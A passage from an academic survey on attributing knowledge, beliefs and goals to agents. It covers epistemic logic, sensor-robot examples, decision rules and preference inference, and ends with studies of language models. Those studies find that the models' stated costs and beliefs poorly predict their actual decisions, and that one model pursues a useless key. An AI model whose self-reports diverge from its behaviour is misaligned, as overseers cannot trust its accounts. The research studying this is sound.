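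An agent satisfies these laws without anyone imposing them and without introspecting. Even a lift controller with no memory of its past and no representation of its own state satisfies them. Halpern and Moses point out that, under this definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it or doing any computation to obtain it. In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call this notion of knowledge external. A process cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense, and the notion is meant for a designer reasoning about the system.

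Agents' knowledge can obey laws that S5 does not include. Fagin and his co-authors describe two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe the weather, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. Suppose that Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but knows that either it is raining and Bob knows this, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry. S5 permits this state of knowledge, but these robots can never reach it. If it were dry, Bob could truthfully tell Alice that he did not know it was raining, and she would conclude that it was dry. They would then have discovered the weather just by talking, although neither knew anything about it beforehand. Since that is impossible, it must be raining in every situation compatible with Alice's state, so she knows that it is raining, contrary to the supposition.

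The argument fails if the fact concerns the communication line between the robots. Alice sends "Hello" over a working line and Bob receives it. He now knows that the line works, but she does not know whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell, because for all he knows, she sent nothing. This is the same state of knowledge as in the first case, but here the robots can reach it. Bob could never send the message that ruled it out in the first case, because he could send it only when the line was down. The laws of knowledge therefore depend partly on the kind of system, so a designer who uses S5 alone may overlook some of them.

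### A robot with an unreliable sensor

A standard example is a robot on a straight track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) takes it from *Reasoning About Knowledge*. The robot starts at 0, and at each step the environment either pushes it one position to the right or leaves it where it is. The robot's only action is to halt, after which it stays put. It should halt at position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor may be wrong by one in either direction, so at position 3 the sensor may read 2, 3 or 4.

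Suppose first that the robot never halts, and that its local state contains only the current reading.

| Reading | Possible positions | Does the robot know it is in positions 2 to 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No, it may be at 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | No, it may be at 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | No |

If the robot is at 3 and the sensor reads 4, the robot is in the region but does not know it.

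A designer might want the robot to follow the rule "if you know that you are in the region, halt". Theorists call this a knowledge-based program, because its condition mentions what the agent knows. A computer cannot execute the rule as it stands, so the designer has to find an ordinary program that halts the robot exactly when the rule requires. From the table, "halt if the sensor reads 3" appears to work, and van der Meyden confirms this in *Knowledge-Based Programs*. With this program, the robot halts only in the region. But it may never halt, because the sensor might read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and by the next step the robot has left the region.

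Van der Meyden then considers the program "halt if the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5". Under this program the robot never reaches 5, because it must first pass through 4, where the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5 and the robot halts. A reading of 4, which could otherwise mean that the robot is at 5, therefore occurs only at positions 3 and 4, and a reading of 5 occurs only at position 4. At each of the three readings the robot knows that it is in the region, so the second program also follows the rule. Unlike the first, it always stops the robot in the region, as long as the environment keeps pushing.

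A reading of 4 from the same sensor therefore gives the robot this knowledge under one program but not under the other. Both attributions are correct, because the two programs produce different sets of runs. This makes it hard to find an ordinary program that implements a knowledge-based one, because what the robot does depends on what it knows, what it knows depends on the possible runs, and the possible runs depend on what it does. Sometimes none exists. Van der Meyden's example is an agent that must set a bit to 1 if it knows that the bit will never be 1. The bit starts at 0, the agent can see it, and nothing else can change it. If the agent leaves the bit alone, it knows that the bit will never be 1, so it should have set it. If it sets the bit, it did not know this, so it should have left the bit alone. Van der Meyden concludes that knowledge-based programs are more like specifications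 than programs.

Memory also affects what the robot knows. Suppose the robot that never halts remembers its previous reading. If that reading was 2 and the sensor now reads 4, the robot was at position 3 at most and has moved at most one step, so it must now be at 3 or 4. It therefore knows that it is in the region, which it could not know from the current reading alone.

Gammie removes the ambiguity between van der Meyden's two programs by requiring that the agent can always tell how much time has passed. Each knowledge-based program then has essentially one implementation, which for the robot is to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more. Gammie gives an algorithm that finds such implementations and a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses a version of the same robot and calls the same halting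 rule "sound and complete".

Which programs follow the rule also depends on how large an error the designer assumes. With a perfect sensor, the robot could halt at a reading of 2. A program may also be safe without following the rule. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (2016) gives an example with a larger region, from 2 to 10. A robot that waits for a reading of 4 always stops inside this region, but it breaks the rule, because it already knows that it is in the region when the sensor reads 3. The delay would often not matter, and a designer who cares only about safety may find the knowledge-based program stricter than she needs.

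### Machines without stored beliefs

An engineer could build the robot's stopping rule as a small circuit whose single output wire carries a current exactly when the sensor reads 3 or more. Whenever the current flows, the robot knows that it is in the region, but it stores no sentence expressing that knowledge.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling designed robots on this principle in the 1980s and called them situated automata. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, analyses knowledge as a relation over time between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. He contrasts this with the view then dominant in AI, that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*,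 show that a machine's knowledge, in Rosenschein's sense, can satisfy S5 without the machine storing any formulas.

To build such a machine, a designer first writes a specification in a logic of knowledge, then compiles it into a digital circuit. According to *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short account of the method, the resulting machine contains no symbolic expressions, and the designer can prove a limit on how long it takes to respond. The designer of a situated automaton does all the logical reasoning before the machine runs. Rao and Georgeff also wanted to keep theorem proving out of the running agent, but their interpreter still stores beliefs and looks up plans.

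This is a disadvantage when circumstances change. Suppose that wear increases the robot's sensor error from one position to two. An agent with a belief base could receive a new sentence about the sensor and, if its rules covered the case, change its behaviour. The circuit would still halt the robot at a reading of 3, when the robot might be at position 1. Someone would have to work out a new threshold and rebuild, or at least reset, the circuit.

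Unlike the method AJPF uses to verify BDI programs, the definition based on runs does not need a belief base, so it applies to any system whose possible states and transitions the designer can describe. A model checker for knowledge, such as MCK, can compute from that description which states the agent cannot tell apart. Gammie notes that MCK can verify the robot's rule for halting at 3 or more.

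### Visible, seen and known

The K operator does not distinguish between the several reasons an agent may fail to know something. Wooldridge and Alessio Lomuscio introduced a logic that does, called VSK, in *Reasoning about Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge* (1999). Its operators express what is visible in the environment, what the agent sees, and what it knows. They are defined over a general model of an agent as a kind of finite-state machine, so like K they describe an actual system.

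Each operator requires a fact to be true throughout a different set of situations. A fact is visible if it is true in every situation that makes the same information available to an observer. The agent sees it if it is true in every situation that would produce the same sensor input, and knows it if it is true in every situation compatible with its local state.

| Fact | Visible? | Seen? | Known? | Reason |
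|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a desk inside | no | no | no | The door is closed |
| The plate reads 38 | yes | no | no | The camera is too coarse to make out the digits |
| The door is blue | yes | yes | no | The program discards information about colour |
| There was a chair by the lift | no | no | yes | The robot saw it earlier and kept a record |

A designer who wants the robot to know the office number has to replace the camera, but she only has to change the program for it to know the colour of the door. Saying only that the robot is ignorant of both would hide this difference.

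General laws about the operators correspond to features of the system's design. For example, "if the agent sees φ, it knows φ" holds for every φ if the robot's local state preserves every distinction in its sensor input. The robot in the table violates this law because it enters the same local state whether the door is blue or green. "If φ is visible, the agent sees φ" requires sensors that pick up all the visible information. Wooldridge and Lomuscio also gave a complete set of axioms for the logic, so every formula that is true in all such machines can be proved from them.

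### Knowing what one cannot work out

Agents in these systems are logically omniscient too, but this is less of a problem here than for KD45. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees carries the information that it is warmer than 20 degrees, whether or not anyone draws the conclusion. Similarly, if an agent's local state excludes every situation in which φ is false, and ψ follows from φ, its local state also excludes every situation in which ψ is false. Knowledge here means the information that the local state carries, so an agent can know ψ without ever thinking of it.

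The idealisation is useful for proving that something is impossible. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will win if they attack at the same time but lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. Each further message adds only one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that an attack would require common knowledge, in which both generals know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. No exchange of messages can produce this if every message might fail to arrive, so generals who insist on certainty never attack. The generals in the proof already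 know everything their histories imply, so better reasoning would not help them.

But the objection applies again when someone uses this kind of knowledge to predict what an agent will do. Suppose the code that opens a door is the smaller of two primes whose product is written on the door. A robot that has read the product knows the code, because the code is the same at every point where the robot has read that number. But if the number is long enough, no practical program could find the code, so the robot will stay outside. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ignores an agent's computing power, and that a notion of knowledge closely tied to action would often have to account for it. In the sensor example, the two notions coincide because the robot only has to compare its reading with 3.

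### What the analyst has to supply

The definition solves only part of the grounding problem, because an analyst still has to choose the runs and the local states. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin and colleagues ask whether a poker player's local state should include his unhappy childhood. Even in a computer network, an analyst may treat a buffer of undelivered messages as an agent or as part of the environment. Adding information to an agent's local state or removing runs from the system gives the agent more knowledge of facts about its surroundings.

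These choices are easier to check than a stipulated accessibility relation. An engineer can test whether the sensor ever errs by more than one, and can read the program to see what it stores. If the sensor sometimes errs by two, a robot that reads 3 may be at position 5, outside the region. In that case the analyst was wrong to ascribe knowledge to the robot, but the robot did not have false knowledge, because knowledge is true by definition.

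The approach must also be extended to represent false belief. Halpern and Moses describe a more general scheme that assigns to each of an agent's possible histories a set of sentences that the agent believes, which may be false. The scheme does not determine this set, so the theorist again has to stipulate it. Another solution is to rank runs by plausibility and say that the agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible points where it has its present local state. For example, an analyst might rank runs as more plausible if the sensor has made fewer errors so far. The robot then believes that it is at position 4 when the sensor reads 4. If it is really at 5, this belief is false, but the robot still knows that it is somewhere from 3 to 5.

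Beliefs defined in this way satisfy KD45, provided that there are always some most plausible points. The ranking also makes explicit the choice between cautious and trusting beliefs for the robot with a door sensor, discussed under model checking. The robot has the cautious beliefs if every situation is equally plausible, and the trusting ones if accurate readings are more plausible. The robot's program doesn't determine which ranking is right. An engineer could base the ranking on measured error rates, but those describe the sensor's reliability, and a person or machine may trust a sensor more than its reliability warrants.

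No ranking of this kind yields goals or intentions. The designer wanted the robot to stop in positions 2 to 4, but the runs show only that it halts when its sensor reads 3 or more. The runs would be the same if she had wanted the robot to stop at the first high reading, whatever its position. Even if the robot's local state contained a stack of unfinished plans, the definition would use the stack only to determine what the robot knows. To attribute a goal, an observer needs a further definition, such as one that compares what the robot did with what it could have done.

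## Attributing beliefs and goals from choices

In a series of papers in the 1990s, including *Modeling Agents as Qualitative Decision Makers* (1997), Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz worked out how an observer can compare what an agent does with what else it could have done. The observer looks for beliefs and goals that would make the agent's actual choices its best ones. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they point out that a description of an agent's beliefs and goals is often easier to construct than a model of its program or physical mechanism.

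### The mental-level model

The model starts from local states and defines knowledge as theorists of distributed systems do, by the worlds that a local state leaves possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, add three elements:

- The plausible worlds are a non-empty subset of the possible worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them.
- The utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number means that the agent likes the outcome better.
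- The decision rule ranks the agent's options by their utilities in the plausible worlds.

The *agency hypothesis* is that the agent always does what its decision rule ranks highest. To attribute beliefs, the observer takes the utility function and the decision rule as given, and looks for a set of worlds that would make the hypothesis true if the agent considered them plausible. The attributed beliefs may be false, as they may be when a theorist ranks runs by plausibility. But the observer does not have to stipulate which worlds are plausible to the agent, because the agent's choices are evidence of this.

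Brafman and Tennenholtz consider several decision rules, none of which requires probabilities:

- *Maximin* picks the action with the highest worst payoff.
- *Minmax regret* picks the action with the smallest greatest regret. The regret of an action in a world is the difference between the best payoff available there and the payoff of that action.
- *Maximax* picks the action with the highest best payoff.
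- The *principle of indifference* picks the action with the highest average payoff.

### Left or right

Suppose a robot has to choose between two roads. Going left is worth 10 if the left road is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while going right is always worth 4. The robot cannot see whether the left road is clear, so both worlds are possible.

| | Clear | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of going left | 10 | 0 |
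| Payoff of going right | 4 | 4 |
| Regret of going left | 0 | 4 |
| Regret of going right | 6 | 0 |

What the robot should do depends on which worlds it considers plausible and on its decision rule.

| Plausible worlds | Choice under maximin | Choice under minmax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | left | left |
| Blocked only | right | right |
| Both | right | left |

If the robot follows maximin and goes right, it must consider "blocked" plausible. If it follows maximin and goes left, it cannot consider "blocked" plausible, so it believes that the road is clear. But if it follows minmax regret, it also goes left when it considers both worlds plausible, because its greatest possible regret is 4 if it goes left and 6 if it goes right. Under minmax regret, going left therefore shows only that the robot has not ruled out a clear road.

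Even when the decision rule is fixed, a choice may fit several beliefs. A maximin robot that goes right may believe that the road is blocked, or it may have no opinion. In such cases Brafman and Tennenholtz prefer the attribution that counts the most worlds as plausible, because it assumes the least about the agent, so they would say that this robot has no opinion.

### When an attribution exists

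Some patterns of choice do not fit any beliefs. In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) give exact conditions under which the choices of a maximin agent fit some beliefs, when the observer knows the agent's utilities. They assume that some worlds may be more plausible than others, and that the agent considers only the most plausible worlds among those possible in its local state.

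An agent's choices can reveal this ordering. If our robot goes left when both worlds are possible, it must be ignoring "blocked", since otherwise maximin would send it right. It therefore treats "clear" as more plausible than "blocked". Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that a suitable ordering exists if and only if the agent's choices meet two conditions. (They assume that no two payoffs are equal, so going right would have to pay slightly different amounts in the two worlds.)

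1. The comparisons never form a circle. For example, a robot must not treat "clear" as more plausible than "blocked", "blocked" as more plausible than "flooded", and "flooded" as more plausible than "clear".
2. Suppose the agent prefers action a to action b, and take the world where b does worst among the most plausible ones. The agent must still prefer a to b when only that world and any one of the other most plausible worlds are possible.

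If the observer may choose the utilities too, the conditions are different. *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) showed that two axioms characterise maximin, and a later paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz extends the result to minmax regret and, in a slightly different form, to maximax. One axiom is closure under unions. If the agent prefers a to b when the possible worlds are V, and also when they are W, it must prefer a to b when they are the union of V and W. The other axiom requires that the comparisons between outcomes implied by the agent's choices not contradict one another. For example, a robot that goes left when it knows the left-hand road is clear, and right when it knows that road is blocked or cannot tell, must consider going left when the road is blocked worse than going right when it is clear.

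An agent that scores each action by the average of its best and worst payoffs can violate closure under unions. In the following case, it prefers a to b when only w1 and w2 are possible (5 against 4) and when only w3 and w4 are possible (9.5 against 9), but it prefers b to a when all four are possible (6.5 against 5).

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

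The principle of indifference violates the axiom for a different reason. Its result depends on how finely the observer divides up the worlds. If both worlds are plausible, going left yields 5 on average, so the robot goes left. But if the observer distinguishes a road blocked by a tree from one blocked by a van, the average falls to about 3.3, so the robot should go right. Splitting a world this way makes no difference under the other rules.

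These theorems require much more information than most observers have. The observer has to know how the agent would rank all its actions in every local state, including what it would do if its favourite action were unavailable. The theorems also assume a local state for every set of worlds, although Brafman and Tennenholtz say they can relax this assumption. An observer with a few recorded choices can find that the agent violates a condition, but cannot confirm that it satisfies all of them.

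### Predicting the next action

In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, a robot has to find a can that is at A, B or C, and it can recognise the can from two metres away. The robot's utility is 30 minus the distance it travels. The observer knows this utility and assumes that the robot follows maximin.

The observer first attributes beliefs to the robot, which sets off along a path between the direct routes to A and B. If it believed that the can was in one particular place, it would go straight there, and if it considered all three places plausible, it would keep closer to the middle. So the observer concludes that its plausible worlds are those with the can at A or B. Next, she revises these beliefs to include what the robot has learned. If the robot comes close enough to see the can at B, only that world remains plausible. Finally, she works out the robot's best action given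 the revised beliefs, and predicts that it will turn towards B.

For the middle step, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent keeps all and only the plausible worlds that fit its new information. If none fits, its new plausible worlds may be any of those still possible. If the agent remembers all its earlier local states, this is equivalent to ranking the possible starting points by plausibility and always believing in the highest-ranked ones that remain.

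A real agent may not change its beliefs in this way, or may have no beliefs at all. But Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the assumption usually doesn't limit which behaviour the observer can explain. If some beliefs fit the agent's behaviour at the start and whenever new information rules out all its plausible worlds, then beliefs that change in this orderly way fit its behaviour throughout. The proof requires the agent to satisfy the sure-thing principle, which is closure under unions for sets of worlds that do not overlap. The result shows that orderly beliefs would explain the agent's behaviour so far, but not that they will predict what it does next.

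### Letting the utilities vary

If the observer does not know what the robot wants, many more attributions fit. Here are four explanations of why it goes left.

| Plausible worlds | Utilities | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | As before | Maximin |
| Both | As before | Minmax regret |
| Both | Going left is worth 5 on a blocked road, because the robot likes the view | Maximin |
| Blocked only | Going left is worth 10 on a blocked road, because the robot wants to get stuck | Maximin |

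A complete record of the robot's choices would rule out some of these, but not enough to determine the decision rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that maximin can represent an agent's choices exactly when minmax regret can, though usually with different utilities. The observer can turn a regret-minimising robot into a maximin robot by replacing each payoff with minus its regret. Going left is then worth 0 if the road is clear and −4 if it is blocked, and going right is worth −6 and 0. The worst results are now −4 for left and −6 for right, so the maximin robot goes left when both worlds are plausible. It also goes left when it knows that the road is clear and right when it knows that it is blocked, so the two robots make the same choice in every local state.

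Brafman and Tennenholtz report that if an observer is free to choose the utilities she attributes to an agent, ranking worlds by plausibility does not let her represent any more patterns of choice. She could represent the same choices by treating every possible world as plausible and adjusting the utilities. In this model, choices are therefore evidence about the agent's beliefs only if something else limits what the agent might want.

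### Preferences and errors

Economists face the same problem in the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed to derive people's preferences from their choices. The theory assumes that people choose rationally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say this is often an acceptable approximation, but note that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

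An observer can try to infer what a person wants from her behaviour without assuming that she is rational. One way is to represent her by a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. Suppose our robot can now see the road, and goes left when it is clear and right when it is blocked. All of these descriptions fit:

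| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The payoffs in the original example | It takes the best action |
| The opposite of those payoffs | It takes the worst action by its own standards |
| Nothing | It follows fixed instructions |
| To do exactly what it does | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. Without further assumptions, if a machine tries to help people by inferring what they want, any policy it follows could fall short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible policy does.

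The simplest explanation is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The description with opposite payoffs is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two descriptions can be built directly from the robot's behaviour, which any complete description has to reproduce, so they are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of a human being would be much longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine, and how much it affects what they will pay for chocolate.

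The argument about minus signs is the strongest part of this case because it requires only a programming language in which negating a function is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts of people are complicated, though they support this with evidence from psychology. For example, people disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

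They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as reasonable behaviour or which goals are likely, and that she cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. The agency hypothesis is also a normative assumption. It excludes a robot that always does what it likes least, and it allows a robot that wants nothing only if every action is equally good. It also limits the use of the last description, because utility in Brafman and Tennenholtz's later model depends on the world and the action, but not on what the agent knows. The observer therefore cannot explain each choice by giving the robot a new taste in each local state.

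### Fixed utilities and normal behaviour

Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the agency hypothesis on the grounds that people build machines for a purpose, so a machine acts as an agent of its designer. This is a good reason to fix the utilities of a delivery robot that works as intended, but a poor one when the observer wants to find out whether the machine has the goals its designer intended, because the observer would already be assuming that it does.

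Fixing utilities independently of the decision rule is also harder than it seems. Suppose one action always yields 1, while another yields 1,000 in 99 worlds and nothing in the hundredth. Maximin recommends the first, which seems absurd if the numbers are dollars. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that the numbers are utilities, and that a utility has no meaning until someone specifies the decision rule that uses it. If so, an observer who knows the payoffs can't infer the robot's beliefs without evidence that the robot values those payoffs in the way the rule requires.

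Another approach is to assume that an agent normally follows a plan that is optimal by some standard. *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* (Lang 2004) takes this approach and shows how much the predictions depend on the standard. In one example, an agent at A wants to reach G and can move along the edges of a small graph. If the observer assumes that it takes the shortest route, she predicts that it will go to D. If she assumes only that it avoids useless steps, it may go to C, D or F. If she assumes only that it will get to G somehow, she cannot rule out any move.

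The agent may also do something that no sensible plan includes, such as starting by going to B when B is not on any efficient route to G. An observer who assumes that the agent chose an optimal plan at the outset and will stick to it cannot predict what it will do next. An observer who assumes that it can notice its mistake predicts that it will go back to A. Lang suggests using the first assumption where it gives a prediction and the second where it does not. This seems reasonable for prediction, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. The observer can call the move to B a mistake only if she knows that the agent wants to reach G. Otherwise, she might equally conclude that it wanted to visit B.

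### Offering more choices

An observer can also offer the agent more varied choices. Suppose she changes the payoff of going right and records when the robot switches.

| Attribution | The robot goes left if going right pays |
|---|---|
| "Clear" is the only plausible world | less than 10 |
| Both are plausible; maximax | less than 10 |
| Both are plausible; minmax regret | less than 5 |
| Both are plausible; principle of indifference | less than 5 |
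| Both are plausible; maximin | less than 0 |
| "Blocked" is the only plausible world | less than 0 |

A robot that switches at 5 does not follow maximin with the listed payoffs. The observer could find out whether it minimises regret or uses averages by adding another way for the road to be blocked. This lowers the switching point for averages to about 3.3 but leaves the one for regret at 5. She could separate the last two attributions by offering a bet that wins 5 if the road is blocked and loses 1 if it is clear. A robot that is sure the road is blocked would accept, while a maximin robot that considers both worlds plausible would refuse.

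These experiments work only if the robot's beliefs and decision rule stay the same from one choice to the next, and if it cares about the payoffs on offer. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions of this kind, including that the agent chooses optimally and that the observer can design the environments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that more environments resolve uncertainty about the goal of an agent known to choose optimally, but argue that they don't resolve the uncertainty that arises when the agent may be irrational.

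Even a rational agent with a known goal may be unpredictable in situations where the observer has not studied it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The system knows exactly how each treatment affects ordinary patients, including their blood pressure, and wants as many good outcomes as possible. The observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

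Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the system might have. Both give the same probabilities for everything that happens to ordinary patients under either treatment, but they differ for patients on the extra drug. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The system's choice would depend on which model it had, and an observer could not determine this from the observed data.

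The data still narrow the possibilities. In this example, the system's expected advantage from choosing treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out at least one action after such a change. Roughly, this is easier if the new situation was already common among the cases she observed. More varied choices therefore help most when they were made in situations like those she wants to make predictions about.

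### Attributing beliefs and costs to language models

A doctor who diagnoses an illness that she thinks is 20% likely must consider a missed illness more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks it is 50% likely, the same decision shows only that she considers a missed illness worse than a false alarm. Researchers who want to infer what a language model values from its decisions therefore need to know what the model believes.

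Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for their beliefs in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models patient descriptions from four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then estimated the relative penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained these choices, allowing for some randomness.

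The table shows how often each model made the decision implied by its stated probabilities and a given set of costs. The last column is for trials in which the prompt also contained the model's earlier probability.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from its decisions | Estimated costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
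| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own costs predicted their decisions poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the estimated costs, because the researchers fitted them to these decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. A high score is easier to reach there, because a very low cost of deferral explains most of the choices.

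The experiments also tested whether beliefs and costs can be separated. If they can, telling a model the true probability should change its beliefs but not its costs. But predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in the models' decisions. Re-estimating the costs as well raised the correlation to 0.75. Stating the probability had made the models behave as though deferring had a higher cost. An observer who assumed fixed costs would have misread the change in behavior as a change in belief alone.

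The method also relies on the stated probabilities, although the results changed little when Yamin and colleagues added noise to them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test such statements without assuming any particular utilities. They use two conditions:

- Once we know the stated probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model says "30%" for many patients, and those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others. Its decisions then contain information that its stated probability leaves out.
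- As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

They prove that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs would behave as the model does if and only if the model's behaviour meets both conditions. Like Brafman and Tennenholtz, they have to restrict the utilities to make this a real test. If utility could depend on the description of the patient, as well as on the illness and the action, an observer could explain any behaviour by assigning the highest utility to whatever action the model takes for each description. Every model's stated beliefs left out some information that its decisions contained, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

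### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. A simple measure is how often it takes the best action for that goal, but this doesn't distinguish a system that lacks the ability from one that isn't pursuing the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a proposed utility function predicts what the system does, following Dennett's idea that a goal is whatever makes behaviour predictable. Tom Everitt and colleagues compare what a system achieves with what its abilities allow, and find that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance.

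Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The model saw the whole grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to depend on accidental features of the layout.

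The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the others took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

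This small experiment raises the problem of separating preferences from errors. The model may have wanted the key, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal and wrongly expected the key to help. An observer could lengthen the detour to the key to see when the model stops taking it, but a weak desire for the key and a weak belief that it might be useful could make the model stop at the same length. For reasons like these, Arghal and colleagues also examine the model's internal activity. They find that it contains a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and that the model's moves broadly fit this map.

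Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, they argue that behavioural measures have problems when goals are vague or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) suggests, however, that interaction might sometimes help. In that study, behaviour in a single-agent navigation task revealed agents' motivations almost perfectly but their "belief systems" less than half the time. This was partly because an agent working alone could behave neutrally indefinitely. Competition or negotiation might force it to take sides, and an observer could also ask it to explain its decisions. Yamin and colleagues' results give a reason to check such explanations against the agent's behaviour.

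## Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions from observed histories

An observer can record over time what an agent saw and heard before it acted, as well as what it did. Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, define all three BDI attitudes as patterns in this record, without assuming that the agent has matching inner states. Other researchers infer the goal or plan that explains a few observed actions, or infer which of the observer's own beliefs another agent probably shares.

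### Traces and beliefs

A trace lists an agent's inputs and outputs at each numbered moment. The inputs are what the agent observes and what others tell it. The outputs are its decisions to act, send a message or check something. The observer needs a set of traces, which Jonker and colleagues compare to what a biologist learns by repeatedly studying an animal in different circumstances.

They describe traces in a formal language with variables for moments and for whole traces. This language can express that food was visible at some moment before t, and it can compare two possible histories, as in "exercise improves skill". The attitudes require only a small part of it. The most important statements in that part are *past statements*, which concern only what has happened up to a given moment, so an observer can check them before the agent's next action.

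The definition of belief is a past statement:

Belief(p, t) is true if and only if the agent received the information that p at some moment t₀, no later than t, and did not receive the information that p is false at any moment from t₀ to t.

If a robot sees an open door at nine o'clock and learns nothing more about it, it still believes at ten that the door is open, even if someone has closed it. Beliefs can therefore be false, unlike knowledge defined from local states. Jonker and colleagues prove that an agent never believes both p and its negation if its inputs are always correct. Their definition seems to guarantee this even when some inputs are wrong, because newer information cancels older information, and an agent that receives p and its negation at the same moment believes neither.

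The agent is not logically omniscient, but only because it draws no conclusions. A robot that hears that it is raining, and that the ramp is wet whenever it rains, does not believe that the ramp is wet until it sees that it is or someone tells it so. Jonker and colleagues allow more complicated definitions, for example to account for unreliable sensors or speakers.

### Conditions for intentions and desires

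An intention connects the agent's past with its later actions. The observer chooses an action and an opportunity for it, then looks for a statement γ that meets two conditions in every trace:

- *Sufficiency*: whenever γ is true and the agent believes that it has the opportunity, it performs the action at that moment or later.
- *Necessity*: whenever the agent performs the action, γ was true and the agent believed that it had the opportunity, both at the same moment, either then or earlier.

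Desires relate to intentions as intentions relate to actions, with an "additional reason" in place of the opportunity. Every action therefore comes from an intention, and every intention from a desire. A theorist can drop the necessity conditions to allow actions without intentions or intentions without desires.

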